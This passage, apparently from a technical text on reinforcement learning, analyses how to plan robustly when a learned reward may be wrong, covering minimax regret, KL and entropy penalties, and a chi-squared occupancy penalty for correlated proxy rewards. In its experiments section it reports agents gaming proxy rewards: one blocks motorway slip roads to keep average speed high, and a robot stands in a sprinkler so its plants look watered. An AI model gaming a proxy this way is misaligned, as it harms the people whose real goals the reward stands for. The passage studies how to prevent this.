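When the comparisons provide information about every feature, dividing by √(λ+ζ) instead of √ζ in the proof removes the problem. Here λ is the smallest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix, which measures how much information the data provide about the least-explored direction. If λ is 99 times ζ, the last term falls to a tenth of its size. The other terms can still be very large, because they contain a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the compared runs. For ten-step runs with L = W = 1, this factor is about 485 million.

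Both values in the bound are computed under the same dynamics. If the developer evaluates the policy in the learned dynamics model, the simulation lemma's dynamics term must be added to the bound.

### Three ways to plan for an uncertain reward

If the bound on the loss is too high, the developer can look for a policy that depends less on R̂ being exactly right. Suppose there are three routes, and the true reward is either R̂ or an alternative R₂.

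| Route | Value under R̂ | Value under R₂ |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 |
| B | 8 | 2 |
| C | 4 | 4 |

Worst-case planning maximises the policy's lowest value under any reward in the set. Minimax regret minimises the policy's largest loss under any of these rewards, compared with the best policy for that reward. Kevin Regan and Craig Boutilier proposed this criterion for uncertain rewards in 2009 and also used it to decide which questions to ask a user about the reward. A third approach maximises R̂ but penalises departures from a trusted reference policy π₀, such as existing human behaviour. Here the penalty is α = 4 times the KL divergence from a π₀ that takes B and C equally often and never takes A.

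| Method | Choice | Loss if R̂ is right | Loss if R₂ is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise R̂ | A | 0 | 4 |
| Worst-case value | C | 6 | 0 |
| Minimax regret | B | 2 | 2 |
| Stay near the reference | 73% B, 27% C | 3.1 | 1.5 |

Worst-case planning picks C because C is worth 4 under either reward. If R̂ is correct, this choice loses 6, the largest loss in the table. The reference penalty does not use R₂, so its loss under R₂ is low only because the reference happened to avoid A.

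Worst-case planning also depends on where each reward's zero lies. Adding 1 per step to R₂ raises all of its values by 10 without changing its ranking of the routes. But the lowest values of A, B and C become 10, 8 and 4, so worst-case planning switches from C to A. Minimax regret still picks B, because the constant cancels when policies are compared under the same reward. Multiplying R₂ by 10, however, changes the minimax-regret choice to 25% B and 75% C. Both criteria therefore need care with inferred rewards, which have no natural scale.

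### When worst-case planning changes nothing

The rewards within ε_R of R̂ are a natural set for a developer to consider. The worst reward in this set is R̂ − ε_R everywhere, so worst-case planning picks the same policy as planning with R̂.

Minimax regret over the same set of rewards can give a smaller worst-case loss. Suppose the learned rewards are 0.97 for route A and 0.98 for route B, with ε_R = 0.03. A may then be better by up to 0.5 in value, or B by up to 0.7, so always taking B could lose 0.5. An agent that instead picks B with probability 58% at the start, and A otherwise, loses at most 0.29 on average. If R̂ was right, this agent loses only 0.04 on average compared with always taking B.

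Worst-case planning becomes useful when some rewards are more uncertain than others. Let ε(s, a) be the error limit for each state and action. The worst reward is then R̂ − ε, and the policy that maximises it has

regret ≤ 2/(1−γ) × Σ d_π*(s, a) ε(s, a)

The bound follows because the policy's true value is at least its value under R̂ − ε. This is at least the value of the truly best policy π* under R̂ − ε, and R̂ − ε is at least R − 2ε. The bound depends on possible errors only where π* goes, so a large possible error elsewhere does not weaken it.

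This solves the earlier problem of the unusual state, where the learned reward was 10, the true reward was 0 and the ordinary reward was 1. If the developer allows for an error of 10 in that state, its cautious reward is 0, so the agent stays away. But if the learned reward was right, the agent gets only 10 when it could have gotten 100 by staying in the unusual state.

Both criteria are easy to apply to a short list of possible rewards. Minimax regret is much harder to apply to large sets, because the computer must search over the possible rewards and also find the best policy for each one.

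### Why a penalty on the policy protects against reward errors

Worst-case planning and penalties on the policy are closely related. Derman, Geist and Mannor (2021), in *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization*, prove the connection in its simplest form. Suppose that in each state the errors in the rewards of the different actions form a vector of length at most b. For a policy with action probabilities π, the worst error vector points directly against π, so the lowest expected reward is

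Σ π(a)R̂(a) − b‖π‖₂

The length ‖π‖₂ is 1 if the policy always takes the same action and smaller if it spreads its choices. The worst-case reward is therefore the ordinary reward minus a penalty for predictable behaviour. Because the error limit applies to each state separately, one can subtract this penalty at every step and then plan as usual.

Suppose that two actions have learned rewards of 1 and 0.9, and b = 0.3. Always taking the first guarantees a reward of 0.7 per step. Taking it 62% of the time, and the second otherwise, guarantees about 0.744, because the limit on total error prevents both rewards from being off by the full 0.3 at once. If R̂ is correct, this mixture yields 0.038 less per step than always taking the first action. If each action's error were limited separately, mixing would not raise the guaranteed reward, since both errors could reach their limits at once.

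The penalty also saves computation. When Derman and colleagues evaluated a policy on a 5 × 5 grid with uncertain rewards and dynamics, searching directly for the worst case took 54.8 seconds, while using the penalty took 0.02 seconds. The penalty for wrong dynamics depends on the size of the value function, so it grows with the effective horizon, as the effect of dynamics errors does in the simulation lemma.

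### Entropy and KL penalties

The KL penalty has a similar interpretation. Let Δ(a) be the amount by which R̂ overstates the reward of action a, and consider all errors for which

Σ π₀(a) exp(Δ(a)/α) ≤ 1

A standard inequality for KL divergence shows that Σ π(a)Δ(a) is then at most α times the divergence of π from π₀, with equality when Δ(a) = α ln(π(a)/π₀(a)). The penalised reward therefore equals the policy's worst expected reward over this set. *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues, 2022) extends the analysis to a wider family of divergences. *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust* (2021) also covers penalties on the whole occupancy.

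*Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (Eysenbach and Levine, 2021) proves a corresponding result for the entropy bonus. Its set limits the average error over the states that the policy visits, so the worst reward in the set can have larger errors in some states than in others. Brekelmans and colleagues replace the entropy bonus with a KL penalty towards a uniform policy. The two objectives differ only by a constant and lead to the same policy, but the set for the KL penalty includes R̂, the reward used in training. This explains why plots of such sets had seemed to show that entropy-regularised policies are not robust even to that reward.

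Within these sets, R̂ can overstate the reward of an action that the reference takes with probability π₀(a) by at most α ln(1/π₀(a)). With α = 1, this limit is 0.69 for an action with probability 50% and 6.9 for one with probability 0.1%, so the protection is greatest for actions that the reference rarely takes. If R̂ overstates the reward of one action, it must also understate that of another. For example, if two actions are equally likely under the reference, α = 1 and R̂ overstates one reward by 0.3, it must understate the other by at least 0.43.

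In the three-route example, the alternative reward R₂ is outside the set because R̂ overstates B by 6 and does not understate C. The penalised value of the policy near the reference is 6.5, which is a lower bound on its value under every reward in the set. But under R₂, the policy is worth only 2.5.

*If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019) proves that an entropy bonus can, in principle, solve a worst-case problem for any set of rewards. The proof uses the logarithm of the robust policy's action probabilities as the reward, so a developer would already need the robust policy to write down that reward.

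If R̂ was right, the KL penalty lowers the learned policy's value by at most α times the discounted sum of the best policy's KL divergence from the reference. For a single choice where the reference takes the best action 10% of the time, this bound is 2.3α. If the reference never takes the best action, there is no such bound, and the agent can never take that action.

### When the learned reward is a correlated proxy

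A developer may have no list of possible rewards and no bound on the error, but may know that R̂ has worked well for ordinary behaviour. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) derives a guarantee from this knowledge. It assumes that R̂ and R have a positive correlation r over the states and actions that a reference policy visits, and allows them to differ by any amount elsewhere.

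Let J̄(π) be a policy's average reward over its discounted time, which is (1−γ)J(π), and let σ_R and σ_R̂ be the standard deviations of the two rewards under the reference. The chi-squared divergence between the occupancies of the new policy and the reference is

χ² = Σ (d_π(s, a) − d_π₀(s, a))²/d_π₀(s, a)

It is at most the coverage ratio minus 1, and it is infinite if the new policy goes somewhere the reference never does. The guarantee is

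[J̄_R(π) − J̄_R(π₀)]/σ_R ≥ (1/r) × ([J̄_R̂(π) − J̄_R̂(π₀)]/σ_R̂ − √((1−r²)χ²))

The proof rescales both rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference. Subtracting r times the true reward from the learned one leaves a remainder with mean 0 and variance 1−r². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, moving from the reference to the new policy changes the remainder's mean by at most √((1−r²)χ²). The rest of the gain in learned reward must come from the true reward.

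By the same inequality, the gain in learned reward is never more than √χ² standard deviations. An improvement is guaranteed only if the policy achieves more than 44% of that maximum when r = 0.9, or more than 87% when r = 0.5. Sometimes no policy does, and then the theorem doesn't guarantee that any policy will improve on the reference.

The theorem suggests maximising the average learned reward minus σ_R̂√(1−r²) × √χ². A developer can estimate r before trying the new policy by labelling a sample of the reference's behaviour.

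### Why the penalty should cover states as well as actions

Language-model developers commonly penalise the KL divergence between the action probabilities of the new policy and those of the reference policy. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no penalty of this kind can give a similar guarantee in general, because small changes in action can lead to very different states. Suppose the reference policy has a 0.1% chance at each step of entering a bad state that it can never leave. If a new policy has a 1% chance, the divergence at each step is only 0.014, but after 100 steps the new policy has a 63% chance of being in the bad state, compared with 10% for the reference.

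This doesn't contradict the worst-case interpretation of KL penalties, because that interpretation limits the reward error in every state, while a correlated proxy can be wrong by any amount in a state that the reference policy rarely visits.

The action and occupancy penalties are equivalent for a chatbot that gives a single response, but they differ for agents that act over many steps. The chi-squared divergence grows much faster than the KL divergence when the new policy does something that was very rare under the reference policy, so it discourages such behaviour more strongly.

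Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalties in five environments:

- In a traffic simulator, the proxy was average speed and the true objective was short journeys. An agent trained on the proxy alone blocked motorway slip roads, which kept the main road fast while other cars waited indefinitely.
- In a pandemic simulator, the proxy left out the political cost of some decisions.
- In an insulin simulator, the proxy put the cost of insulin ahead of the patient's health.
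- A small reward model for a chatbot served as the proxy for a larger one.
- In a grid world, a robot earned proxy reward for standing in a sprinkler, from where all its tomato plants looked watered.

The table shows the median true reward, in thousands for traffic and insulin. Higher is better.

| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Insulin | Chatbot | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
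| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| Proxy, KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Proxy, chi-squared penalty on occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 16.94 | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | not tested | 8.54 |

Training on the proxy without a penalty always did worse than the reference, while training on it with the occupancy penalty always did better. In the insulin task, the action penalty failed because giving slightly less insulin each time eventually moved the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range.

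The occupancy penalty closed about 85% of the gap between the reference policy and a policy trained on the true reward in the traffic and insulin tasks, but only 11% in the pandemic task. Each penalty result also comes from the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward, which a developer could not identify without measuring the true reward.

The occupancy penalty can also lower the policy's value if R̂ was right and the developer underestimated the correlation. Suppose that in the three-route example the reference policy takes A 2% of the time and B and C 49% each, and the developer assumes r = 0.9. The penalised policy takes A about 8% of the time and B otherwise. Its value is 8.2, which is 1.8 less than always taking A. A reference policy that took A more often would reduce this loss.
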